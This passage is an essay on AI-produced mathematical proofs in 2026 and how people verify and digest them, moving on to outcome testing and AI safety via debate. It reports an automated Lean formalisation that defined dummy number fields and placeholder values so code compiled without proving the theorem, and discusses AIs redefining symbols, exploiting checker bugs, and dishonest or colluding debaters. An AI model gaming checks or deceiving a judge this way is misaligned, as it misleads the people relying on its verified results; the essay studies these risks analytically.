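Mathematicians started extending the result at once, which is part of understanding it. The model's proof gave no value for δ, and the short proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014. Even then, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the guaranteed number of unit-distance pairs per point to grow tenfold.

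Emmerich, who says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, took Sawin's criterion as given and looked for better parameters. A search that took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer gave 0.0152. By June, contributors to the mathematics forum MathOverflow had passed 0.036, still far below the 1984 upper bound of 0.333.

Others looked for simpler versions. Levent Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof of Erdős's original, more precise conjecture, that the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. His proof avoids class field towers by adding square roots of ordinary primes to the field, but it doesn't give a fixed δ. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, AI systems turned it into a complete Lean proof in one working day, 11 June. Two well-known mathematicians also wrote explanations for their colleagues. Bloom's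 *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026) appeared on 31 May, and Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on 3 July.

The ideas also worked on other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture. Erdős had expected that in any set of numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must have very many different values. The four found sets of real numbers where both have fewer than he expected. Sawin also understood the method well enough to explain why it probably won't carry over easily to unit distances in three dimensions, or to the question of how few different distances *n* points can have.

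### A formal proof about nothing

Although specialists had accepted the proof, several groups also tried to formalise it in Lean. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, gave the task to an automated system that had to mark any gaps openly and could not assume theorems as axioms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained almost none of the number theory that the proof needs, so the system defined a "number field" as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code because every line was valid, but the code had nothing to do with real number fields. The run never reached the theorem, because the later geometric steps needed properties that the dummy record didn't have.

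Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reported a much better attempt on 28 May. The company's AI wrote 33,087 lines of Lean that prove the theorem, assuming two results of Golod and Shafarevich. An earlier version misstated these assumptions, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found the errors. Lean could not have found them because it does not check whether assumptions are true, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reported another group's proof, which used the same two assumptions and took only 14,831 lines.

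The mathematician Jun-Yong Park argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that attempts like these show how much formal checking depends on human experts, who must first translate the background mathematics into Lean. His argument soon became much weaker. Buzzard, in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, estimates that the missing theory takes more than 100 pages to prove, and in 2025 he had thought formalising it was a fantasy. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof with no extra assumptions. Under his direction, OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while people had taken nine years to write the 2.3 million lines in Mathlib.

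Two weeks later a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's that Buzzard had once spent a week on. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. Within five minutes he had confirmed that the formal statement expressed the intended claim and that Lean accepted the proof.

### The Jacobian conjecture

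On 19 July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable settled another old question, the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, by finding a counterexample with three variables. Roytburg (2026) reported the result two days later in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. One such function turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Somebody who knows the output can recover the input by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The conjecture says that if inputs close to each other always give different outputs, then all inputs do, and a function of the same kind recovers the input from the output.

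People had verified the Jacobian counterexample by the next morning. A reader can check it with some calculus and two inputs that give the same output, but the check doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* contrasts it with the unit distance proof. The counterexample was hard to find among a vast number of possibilities and quick to check, while the proof applied known techniques to a problem where experts had not thought of using them.

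Terence Tao, who regards digesting a proof as a stage of mathematical work in its own right, also wrote a digestion of the Jacobian counterexample. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, points out that by Tao's own account the digestion reports reasoning that an AI produced for him. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game but learns nothing about chess.

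The comparison is unfair to Tao, who can judge the explanations he passes on, whereas the novice can't judge the moves. Students also learn proofs from teachers who know more than they do. A better test is whether Tao's readers can now explain and extend the counterexample without going back to the AI. Weinreich's argument that people understand best what they have written themselves is stronger. If he is right, a mathematician who only edits an AI's explanation will learn less than one who writes their own.

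### An easier proof in two pages

In *Even more on AI and math*, on the blog AI fails, a computer scientist describes going back to writing the proof himself. In 2015 he posted a problem he could not solve. In 2026 his colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who works in a different area, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested first trying to prove that it was NP-hard, which roughly means no fast method is likely to exist. The model produced a proof in nearly an hour.

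The proof was more than seven pages long, and although it was in the computer scientist's own research area, he could not follow the intuition or keep all the notation in his head. He and O'Donnell asked the AI to look for mistakes, and it found none. He then decided it would be easier to prove the result himself than to understand the AI's proof, and he ended up with a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result.

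It helped him to know which way the answer went, much like Gowers's first hint. But the work took so long that he fell behind on other things, and the problem has several variants he has not tackled. He also doubts that he could have found the proof without the years he spent proving related results. He wonders whether he would have done that work if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour.

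### What made it quick

The unit distance proof was short, which clearly helped, but the computer scientist could not absorb a proof of similar length in his own field. The unit distance proof's use of familiar tools probably mattered more. Litt already knew class field towers, so he had to learn only how this proof used them. In the computer scientist's case, nobody had an existing framework for the AI's notation.

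The unit distance problem was also famous enough that nine strong mathematicians dropped other work to read the solution. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read" and none ever will. Some of those papers may be correct, and specialists could perhaps learn from them, but they have limited time.

Their number may also shrink. Alon told the magazine that he has stopped working on Erdős problems because AI has started to solve them. Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he could not promise them a research career. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia to work at OpenAI.

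## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked but not yet understood

The unit distance proof was short enough for specialists to explain it to one another within weeks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a far more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, but he could not fully explain the proof. Other people had confirmed by the next day that it was correct, but two weeks later they were still working out why.

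### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and a smooth curve called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. Up to a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281 primes. The true count is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is off by 38,263, or about one part in a million. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for every *x* above 2,657, the error is smaller than (√*x* · ln *x*)/(8π), which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion.

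Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Each of the other zeros contributes a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and the further right the zero lies in the complex plane, the faster its wave grows. The hypothesis says that all of them have real part exactly ½, so they lie on one vertical line. A single zero with real part ¾ would eventually cause errors of roughly *x*^¾. At a trillion that would be a billion, about a thousand times the limit above.

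Computers had already found that the first ten trillion or so of these zeros lie on the line, and most number theorists believed the hypothesis. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume it.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. The files contain about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. They prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

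Alpöge got this result by going back and forth with Anthropic's model Claude for weeks, using his own knowledge of the subject to choose the direction. He was looking for a way to imitate a proof by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had shown that a version of the hypothesis holds for curves over finite number systems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, almost all of which came from one simple prompt each.

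Stepanov limited how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution, as (*x* − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeats. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the repeats with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, or a million when *X* is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that by then Claude had left him behind, and the argument had moved into areas he did not know well.

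Alpöge also held back the written version, saying in his note that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to publish. Thomas Bloom said that the length surprised him more than the claim did. Three days after the note, Alpöge admitted that the number was a "joke", and Landymore puts the true length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had let Claude make the text as long as possible because he found the big number funny, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

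### Four checks in a day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's archive passed on all four.

The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition, which experts had already vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces this one-line definition: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. (The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one.) This check rules out a valid proof of the wrong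 theorem, like the automated attempt on the unit distance proof that used dummy number fields.

The second question is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people built the whole archive on their own machines and got the same raw proof, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for what the files contain. But Lean also compiles proofs with steps marked as missing, and only prints a warning. So Andrew Sutherland of MIT listed every axiom that the theorems rely on, and found only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out missing steps, as well as extra assumptions of the kind that spoiled an early version of the formal unit distance proof.

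Third, the code has to prove that exact statement. An AI could have redefined a symbol somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but is actually a trivial statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the archive is identical to it.

The fourth question is whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had got good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel that year, and some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might look for a bug instead. Breitner has never seen one do so without being asked. The communities still ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them, including Breitner's own, come with a formal proof that they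 cannot accept a false proof. All of them worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Breitner's checker went through nearly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

A human-written proof that appeared on the same day was readable but wrong, whereas Alpöge's was right but hardly anyone could read it. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that was equivalent to the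 Riemann hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it set out to prove.

### How long it would take to read

A person reading one line of Lean every ten seconds, which is quick for code that contains real mathematics, would need about 47,000 hours to read all 17 million lines. That is some 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Reading the 60,000-page written version at ten pages a day would take 6,000 working days, which is about the same. That is about four times as long as it would take to read the classification of finite simple groups at the same pace.

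But much of the archive is not new. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), volunteers who started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the proof found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them well-established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. A specialist who already knows those theories could skip most of that code.

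On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. One is written for people and has about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide. The other is as short as they could make it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short edition proves exactly the same five theorems and that six different kernels accepted it.

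| Version | Lines | Hours at ten seconds a line | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 17 million | 47,000 | 24 years |
| Final argument only | 1.1 million | 3,100 | 19 months |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 830 | 5 months |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 210 | 5 weeks |

In five days the proof's reading time fell from 24 years to five weeks, but nobody understood the proof any better as a result. Reading time measures length, and a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one. Someone who spent five weeks on the compact edition would probably learn less than someone who spent five months on the readable one.

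Jay estimates that the compact code corresponds to a written argument of under 1,300 pages, using Alpöge's joke figure for the length of the original. If the original were 60,000 pages, the same method would give about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the compact code packs more into each line.

### What people had worked out by early December

The overall plan of the proof is fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps.

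1. A certain combination of sums over primes stays below about √*x* for every *x* in some stretch from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, and such stretches exist for arbitrarily large *Y*. (The exact limit is *x*^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes.)
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, that zero would leave a trace in the sums that the limit forbids. So no zero lies to the right.
3. The zeros off the real axis come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, and there are none, so they all lie on the line.

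Number theorists have long known how to carry out steps like the second and third. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses the chains of theta lifts and much else.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to write the proof out in the classical style. He wrote his guide with the help of Claude and two rival AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality that plays the same role as Naskręcki's first step. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, and doesn't fully prove any of them. It relies on the Lean files for some of what it needs. A reader who works through the whole guide will therefore know how the end of the proof goes and what remains to be understood.

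Other accounts have followed. McBurnett lists a 73-page one by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, who also worked with Claude and marks the steps he takes on trust. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. By then Axiom, the company that formalised the classification, had extended the method to the zeta functions of families of other number systems, though its results still assume three published theorems.

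Most of these explanations came from AI systems under human direction, and Lean can't check whether they match the formal proof. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier result, OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof did not verify the written version. The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version, but any guide written now could differ from the Lean proof. A mistake in a guide would not invalidate the theorem, but a reader could learn an argument that doesn't work, or that isn't the one in the files.

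### A gap of kind or a gap of pace?

So far the gap looks like one of pace rather than kind. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March Terence Tao expected the solution to such a problem to need either new mathematics or a new link between areas. If Claude had invented a type of mathematics that experts could not get used to, that would be some evidence for a gap of kind. But Zador notes that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof needed such mathematics. The ingredients that Naskręcki and Rubinstein found have names, textbooks and living experts.

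The proof combines an unusual number of ingredients. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Hardly anyone knows all of that, and Alpöge had spent years trying to learn every tool that might help. People will therefore probably first understand the proof the way Hardwig's physicists understood their experiment, with each specialist grasping a part and trusting colleagues for the rest. When the proof appeared, nobody had the whole picture in mind the way Gorenstein once did for the classification. Formal proof may have removed the need for such a person, at least for establishing that a theorem is true.

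Two weeks is too short to rule out a gap of kind, however. Such a gap would show up in the thirteen statements that Rubinstein left unproved, if specialists who know all the tools could follow each line and still not see why the chain of lifts works. But the situation would look much the same if they merely needed a few more months with the argument. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who expected the proof to stand, thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

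### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have had this argument before, over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest such map. They showed that such a map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that if a map containing one of these arrangements needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

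In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had checked the whole proof of the four-color theorem by hand, or could. People had read the strategy, but they believed the crucial lemma on the strength of a computer's output. He thought that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had let something like experimental evidence into their subject and had changed what they meant by "proof" without noticing.

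To show what worried him, he imagined mathematicians on Mars, one of whom is a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Then he begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. The other Martians can find their own proofs of some of his results but not others. They respect him so much that they accept the results anyway, under the heading "Simon says".

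Alpöge's archive is better evidence than Simon's word, because anyone with a big enough computer can check all of it. It is also easier to trust in that respect than the proof Tymoczko criticised, which relied on a program that nobody had verified. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier removed that doubt in 2005 with a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. But Appel and Haken's computer had only repeated one routine job thousands of times, so anyone who understood how to shrink one arrangement knew in principle what the machine did with the rest. In the Riemann proof, people had understood the outer steps by early December, but the new ideas were in the part they had not yet surveyed.

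### What mathematicians gained

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs matter because people can understand and share them. An ordinary proof gives its reader a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because in principle the reader can check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that published proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians rely on one another for areas they don't know. A formal proof doesn't need a reader who can check it, and they think the flood of AI proofs should make mathematicians ask whether that is what they wanted from a proof.

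Buzzard, who has done as much as anyone to promote Lean, made a similar complaint: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check there is, but doesn't expect mathematicians to be content with it.

I think the point about testimony is weaker than it looks. Almost everyone who used the classification of finite simple groups relied on testimony too, whereas a mathematician who runs an independent checker on the Riemann proof depends on a computer and a short program, not on anyone's opinion. The complaint about insight is much harder to answer. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so they learned little from its confirmation. They had hoped for the ideas that a proof would bring.

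A theorem is useful even to people who can't explain it, so "empty" is still too strong. Results that began with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" no longer need the assumption. Volunteers have already removed it formally from Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every *n* above 5,040 add up to less than *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, where *e*^γ is about 1.781. For 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is 39,878. The volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to prove the inequality for every such *n*, without needing to know how his proof works.

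### From first proof to textbook

In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, the Riemann hypothesis has been "verified" since 21 November but is not "understood", because nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end, defend its hardest step without pointing to the Lean files, or say which part could be replaced. On their account, mathematicians may use such a result but should not present it as something their field understands.

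Tao describes several stages between the two labels. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he separated generating a proof from digesting it. Digesting a proof includes explaining it to people who did not find it, refereeing, publication and finally what he calls canonicalization, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers canonicalization the most valuable stage. He thinks mathematicians have given too much credit for being first because proofs used to be scarce, which they no longer are.

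An old example is the theorem that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Each version of the proof explained more than the one before. Paolo Ruffini came close to proving the theorem in 1799, in 500 pages that most mathematicians ignored. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. Students today usually learn a later proof based on the work of Évariste Galois, which also shows which particular equations can be solved this way.

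On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes second, and the Riemann proof last, since it existed only in Lean. Formal checking had let the Riemann proof skip refereeing, which normally happens after someone has written an exposition. Checking a proof before anyone has explained it may become common, and it removes one of the reasons people had for reading new proofs carefully.

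AI systems can also help people digest proofs, as Rubinstein's guide shows, but Tao calls their record on exposition "decidedly mixed". They tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

The shortening of the Riemann proof is evidence about how AI systems write. When the rh-trim volunteers deleted everything that the final theorem did not use, they could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and the result never compiled. Sernau's rewrite, however, eliminated more than 99 percent of it. The original proof therefore used almost all of its code, but in a very roundabout way. Claude had no reason to be brief, since Lean accepts a long proof as readily as a short one and Alpöge had encouraged the length.

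*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs* (2026) is about how to measure such differences. If two teams prove the same theorem within weeks of each other, have they found the same proof? And if experts call an AI's proof "horrendous" to read, can anyone measure how far it is from a human one? Logicians have long studied the first question under the name "identity of proofs". For example, one can prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² by algebra, or by building a square of dots out of L-shaped layers. Most people would call these two different proofs, but it isn't obvious how a computer should count them. A good measure would replace experts' impressions with numbers. Even then, a proof could be far from anything a human would write and still be easy to learn, as many mathematicians found with the unit distance construction.

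Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, compared how widely several proofs draw on different fields. He calculated the effective number of fields, which equals *N* if a proof's steps are spread evenly over *N* fields and is smaller if most of the steps fall into a few. He also measured how often a step in one field relies on a step in another. He thinks Claude's approach resembles the way Deep Blue played chess, by searching further than any person could.

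I would not put much weight on the comparison yet. Zador's software assigned steps to fields automatically, and for two of the proofs it relied on little more than file names. *The Lean Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map of the archive, shows how uncertain such assignments are. Its automatic classifier agrees with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. The comparison with Deep Blue also leaves out Alpöge, who chose the route that Claude searched. Still, breadth would explain much of why the proof is hard to absorb. A number theorist can follow one new idea in a field they know more easily than twenty established ideas from more fields than any one person knows.

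### If the AI were withdrawn

If Claude and every system like it stopped working tomorrow, mathematicians would still have the proof, because it is a text. They could check it without AI, since the compact edition builds in an hour or two on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, and the checkers are ordinary programs that people maintain. They could also keep using the theorem and everything that follows from it.

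Mathematicians could also keep learning the proof, more slowly. The Lean files contain a complete argument for each of Rubinstein's thirteen statements, so anyone who got stuck could look up the next step. This is better than the position of a Go player, who can see a program's move but not the reason for it, or the one mathematicians feared in 2015, when perhaps only four people understood the classification. Specialists in theta lifts or Galois representations could take on the components they know, and a few dozen of them could probably cover the 300,000-line edition in months. They would need a reason to spend the time, and perhaps Alpöge's promised write-up to start from.

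They would lose the ability to get more results like these. Sernau's rewrite took days, and Axiom extended the method within ten days of the release. People working without AI might need years for either. They could not yet adapt the proof to a new problem with any confidence, because that requires knowing which features of the argument matter. To prove another conjecture, they would have to find the proof themselves, with the techniques they understood before 20 November.

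## Checking without understanding: laboratory tests and debates

Lean let mathematicians accept the Riemann proof before anybody understood it. Medicine, engineering and government have nothing like Lean, so people in those fields need other ways to check an adviser who knows more than they do. They can follow the advice and see what happens, or they can have an equally knowledgeable critic attack it and then judge the argument themselves. Doctors have long tested drugs on patients, and courts have long heard a lawyer for each side.

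### Testing by outcome

Doctors have used general anaesthesia, lithium and metformin for decades without a full account of how they work. They can easily tell whether an anaesthetic has worked, because the patient sleeps through the operation. Most drugs are harder to judge, because some patients would have got better anyway. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment and 65 percent recover with a new drug. A doctor who gives it to ten patients can expect about six or seven recoveries, but even with a useless drug, the chance of seeing at least six is more than one in three. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, about 130 would recover with the drug and 100 without it. Chance alone produces a gap that large in only about one trial in 400.

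This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the drug works, so it would be the same for a drug that an AI proposed for reasons no pharmacologist could follow. Carter points out that a discovery is useful only once it becomes a therapy, a material or a policy. At that stage people can often test it, even if the reasoning behind it is strange.

Many modern drugs work by binding, or sticking, to a particular target molecule. Suppose an AI designs new proteins to do this, and only 11 percent of them bind to their targets in the laboratory.

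A laboratory can make good use of a designer that is wrong 89 percent of the time, though nobody would keep a doctor with that record. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that makes 20 has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and one that makes 40 has a 99 percent chance. The biologists don't have to know why the successful design binds or why the others don't. They only need a cheap, quick test and harmless failures.

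The test also has to take place in the real world. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes the protein model GPT-4b micro, says that scores calculated on a computer often have limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins. Binding is only the first thing a drug has to do. A protein that binds perfectly might still be toxic, and finding that out takes animal studies and then clinical trials, where failures do real harm and results take years.

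Particle physics offers a similar case. Top quarks decay almost instantly, so physicists identify them from the spray of particles they leave behind. The traditional method looks for signs that physicists understand, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) describes neural networks that do significantly better after training on simulated collisions, with no physics built in. Researchers have extracted some simple, understandable measurements from such networks, but the full network always outperforms them. Schwartz expects this gap to widen and thinks physicists should stop hoping to close it.

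Physicists can still measure how accurate the network is, because in a simulated collision they know whether there was a top quark. But if the simulation is wrong about something, the network would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. So checking a network that nobody understands still requires people who understand the simulation.

### One result, after twenty years

Outcome tests work badly for a decision whose result appears only once, a long time later. Suppose an AI recommends a new pension system whose success will become clear in twenty years, and officials can't follow its reasoning. To tell whether the AI gets such decisions right nine times in ten or only six times in ten, they would need at least eight decisions, all successful, before the evidence favoured the higher figure by 20 to 1. A laboratory can test eight proteins at once, but a country that makes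 one such decision every twenty years would need 160 years to collect eight results.

The single result would also be hard to interpret. If the pension fund ran out of money, the cause might be a bad plan or a war, and there would be no identical country that kept the old system for comparison. A comment on AI safety researcher John Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives a similar example. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and the launch fails. A worker who built one connector can't tell whether it was to blame, because finding out would itself be a large and expensive project.

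Officials could also ask the AI for forecasts about next year and check how often they come true. This is how astronomers earn trust in an eclipse prediction for the next century, and it works because they use the same theory to predict next year's eclipse. But an AI might be excellent at forecasting next year's tax receipts and poor at judging how people will behave under rules that nobody has tried. Similarly, KataGo's long record of victories did not show how it would respond to a plan that strong players never tried.

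### Why checking can be easier than finding

People who can't wait for the outcome have to examine the reasons for the advice. This can work because examining an answer often takes less skill than producing it. The usual example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. To factor 8,051 by hand, you could try dividing it by each prime in turn, and you would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. If someone tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer could check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

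Wei gives more everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a person can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works even though a team of engineers took years to write it.

However, a website can appear to work and still have hidden faults. Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, suggests in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second AI could help people find them. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if another model points to a suspected bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real.

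### Debate before a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a general method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports or compare every destination. The debaters, who know all the arguments, pick out the one line of argument that matters, and the judge only has to settle its last step.

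A judge who can only add and test whether one number at a time is prime could never count all the primes up to a trillion, but could still judge a debate about the total. Suppose Alice states a wrong total. Bob asks how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two answers have to add up to her total, so at least one must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half, and so on. After 40 splits they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. If Alice's total is right, she can answer every challenge truthfully and Bob can't win.

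Irving and colleagues made this precise with the mathematics of computation. Their judge, *H*, is a program that gets only polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one adviser hands the judge an answer to check, the judge can settle the questions that computer scientists call NP, which include factoring. With two debaters the judge can settle a question *q* whenever it comes down to

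∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge accepts her case. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could settle with limited memory, given unlimited time. One such question is who would win from a given position in Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur could not work out the answer, but could watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

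The judge may learn very little from such a debate. A judge who accepts the count of primes after 40 splits has good reason to believe it but knows only whether one number is prime. They still couldn't explain why there are that many primes, or count the primes up to two trillion without the debaters' help.

The result assumes perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same AI, which are equally strong. The debaters also have to keep competing, or they could agree on the same lie. The original theorem also let the honest debater do unlimited computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced new rules under which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses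 exponentially many.

Real arguments don't always split as neatly as a count of primes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't rebut it briefly and simply. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

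The theorem also replaces the human judge with a program that makes no mistakes about the last step, whereas people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues think only experiments can settle their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their own experiment, the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it got 59.4 percent of them right. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to say in advance which false digit it was arguing for.

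### Wentworth's objection

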